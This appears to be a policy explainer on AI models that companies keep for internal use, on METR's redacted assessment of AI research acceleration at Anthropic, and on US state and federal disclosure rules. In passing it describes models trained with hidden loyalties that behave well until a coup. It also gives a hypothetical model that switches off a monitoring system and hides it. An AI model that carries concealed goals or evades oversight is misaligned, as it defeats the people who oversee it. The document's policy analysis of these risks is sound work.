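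Davidson and his co-authors also worry about secret loyalties. An insider at a company could train a model to seem obedient to whoever buys it while really serving the insider. If the army bought the model, the insider might be able to turn the army's systems against the government. Testers could easily miss such a loyalty, because the model might behave perfectly until the coup.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several other parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. With several suppliers, a secret loyalty in one company's model would not give one person control of all those systems.

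A coup by a company's chief executive is rather unlikely, because somebody would first have to connect the model to weapons and government systems. That takes years, and generals or legislators could object. These obstacles offer less protection against a president or a defence minister, who already has the authority to order that work and could present it as ordinary modernisation.

Competition is another protection. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went on sale within a month of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, and Mills's sources say both companies now have powerful internal models. If rivals are that close, nobody has exclusive access for long. However, still only two or three companies would have access, and outsiders cannot measure how far one is ahead without seeing the models.

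If staff at the leading companies struggle to control their best models, a plotter who relied on one to seize a country might also lose control of it. That makes a successful human coup less likely, but it could make an attempt even more dangerous.

The proposal to share models conflicts with the reasons for withholding them. Sharing a model with a rival company's safety staff, or with experts who work for the legislature, would be less risky than selling it to the public, but not risk-free.

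Nobody has shown that anyone at an AI company is planning anything of the kind, and the capabilities the argument depends on may not exist yet. The argument is still useful because exclusive access is much more dangerous if nobody else knows about it. Legislators can prepare for a capability they have been told about, even if they are never allowed to use it.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders see more of its internal work than most companies have. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

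Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept a small team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, working roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the evaluators did not try the unreleased models themselves and had not asked to.

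Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

The main published evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Models that score well on clearly defined tasks may not do as well on messier work.

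*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old speed. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that conclusion hard to believe. Because outsiders could not see these unreleased models, they lacked evidence about the pace of AI, which matters to every government.

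Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much someone can work out from the published figures alone. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has four steps:

1. A model improves because its developer uses more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Computing power has not grown faster than before, so methods must account for all of the acceleration. They would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
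2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery depends on the square root of each.
3. If only the researchers' work increases, it must therefore increase by the square of the speed-up, which is between four and nine times.
4. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the figure may now be about ten.

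In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That agrees closely with Cotra's estimate, but both numbers are weak evidence, because Cotra calls hers very uncertain and the employees voted with emoji in a chat program. If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, companies gain a very large research advantage from models that nobody else can use.

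### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether its conclusions depended on it. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

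*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming finding in the report, but readers cannot check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were also commercially sensitive. Safety is a persuasive reason to redact descriptions of training methods, which a careless competitor could copy. It is a weaker reason to redact forecasts of what next year's model will be able to do, because they would help a government prepare and a competitor would learn much less from them about how to build the model.

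Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data during the assessment. It had agreed to let METR check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed Anthropic.

METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that a member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. An evaluator in this position can tell the public a lot, but it depends on the company's goodwill and cannot make the company change anything.

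### How METR judged Anthropic's own risk reports

The assessment revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

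The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold, measured its own progress and decided what to publish, so someone who read only the public report would not have known how close the decision was.

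In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of employees, which METR thought was too small and too vaguely worded to show much about the overall risk.

In November, Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended version dated 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR had published its assessment five days earlier, but the timing does not prove that the assessment changed the company's mind. Securities law may have had as much influence, since investors can sue a company over misleading statements in such documents.

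### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws that require some disclosure but don't require anyone to release a model. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027.

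The laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a model can qualify even if its developer never releases it. The table compares California's law with New York's, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow California's text closely.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Largely the same |
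| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model they release | Largely the same |
| Who receives incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's law requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. The developer's published framework must also explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously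 injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The public cannot use California's public records law to get these summaries, so officials learn something about internal models and everyone else has to trust them to act on it. A summary a company writes about itself may also leave out a lot, as Anthropic's August report showed.

Illinois's law resembles the other two, but according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A company cannot call off a required audit the way Anthropic called off METR's check on its computing power. How much the audits reveal about internal models will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether they can examine the models and the raw test results or only the company's paperwork.

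### A dangerous discovery in an internal model

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer tests an internal model and finds that it could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Nobody has misused or stolen the model, and the company has no plans to release it.

In California, this discovery would not start the 15-day deadline. The law requires a quick report of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

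- a catastrophic risk has actually caused harm;
- someone has stolen, altered or gained unauthorised access to the weights, and this has led to death or injury;
- the developer has lost control of a model, and this has led to death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model has deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

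A worrying test result is none of these. The company would have to follow its own published framework and include its assessment of the risk in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services, perhaps three months later. It would not have to announce the danger, though it could not make materially false statements about it. New York's amended law should have much the same effect, with the summary going to the state's new office. In Illinois, an auditor might learn of the test result, but not before 2028.

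Now suppose engineers discover on 1 March that the model, while doing ordinary programming work, switched off a monitoring system and hid what it had done. This behaviour shows that the model is materially more dangerous than they had thought, so it is a critical safety incident even though nobody was hurt. The company would have to report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March, and Illinois's similar law would probably require a report too. If the incident put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California would require the company to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

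In both cases the state laws would let the company keep the news from the public, from other developers and from the hospitals or laboratories that might want to prepare. California's officials can share incident reports with the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2027 they will also publish a yearly summary of incidents, without naming the companies. The federal government's classified tests cover only hacking, and companies take part voluntarily.

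A reasonable argument for requiring less urgent reports of test results than of incidents is that companies might test less, or avoid the most revealing tests, if they had to report every alarming result urgently. But officials may then hear about a dangerous ability months after the company does, when other developers could be about to release models that also have it.

An employee who thought the company was hiding the danger would have some protection. California law bars large developers from punishing staff responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, the federal authorities or a manager. The law does not protect staff who talk to journalists, so the people who spoke to Mills had good reason to stay anonymous.

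### Approval, evaluation and liability in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would go further than the state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what else they add:

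| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others |

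Requiring approval before release protects the public from models that companies want to sell, but on its own it does little about models that companies plan to use only internally. It could even make internal use more attractive, because a company could avoid a refusal by never applying. The MONITOR Act would therefore depend on its evaluations to deal with internal models.

Evaluators who work inside a company could learn about a dangerous ability soon after the staff do. Unlike METR, they would get their access from the law rather than from the company. But they would report to the government, so this would do little for the public unless the regulator had to publish at least its conclusions. Davidson and colleagues would also want someone to watch the government, since a president who learned of a powerful secret model might prefer to use it.

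Liability doesn't require anyone to examine the model first. If an internal model broke into another company's computers, that company could sue the developer without showing that anyone had meant it to happen. This gives developers a financial reason to control models they never sell. Liability would be much less useful after a catastrophe, when the damage might be more than any company could pay.

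The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If METR's central estimate is right and the current pace continues, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in about three years.

Congress could learn more without passing any of these bills. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants members to read METR's full report. A committee could do this behind closed doors, so that legislators see the missing evidence but Anthropic's competitors don't.
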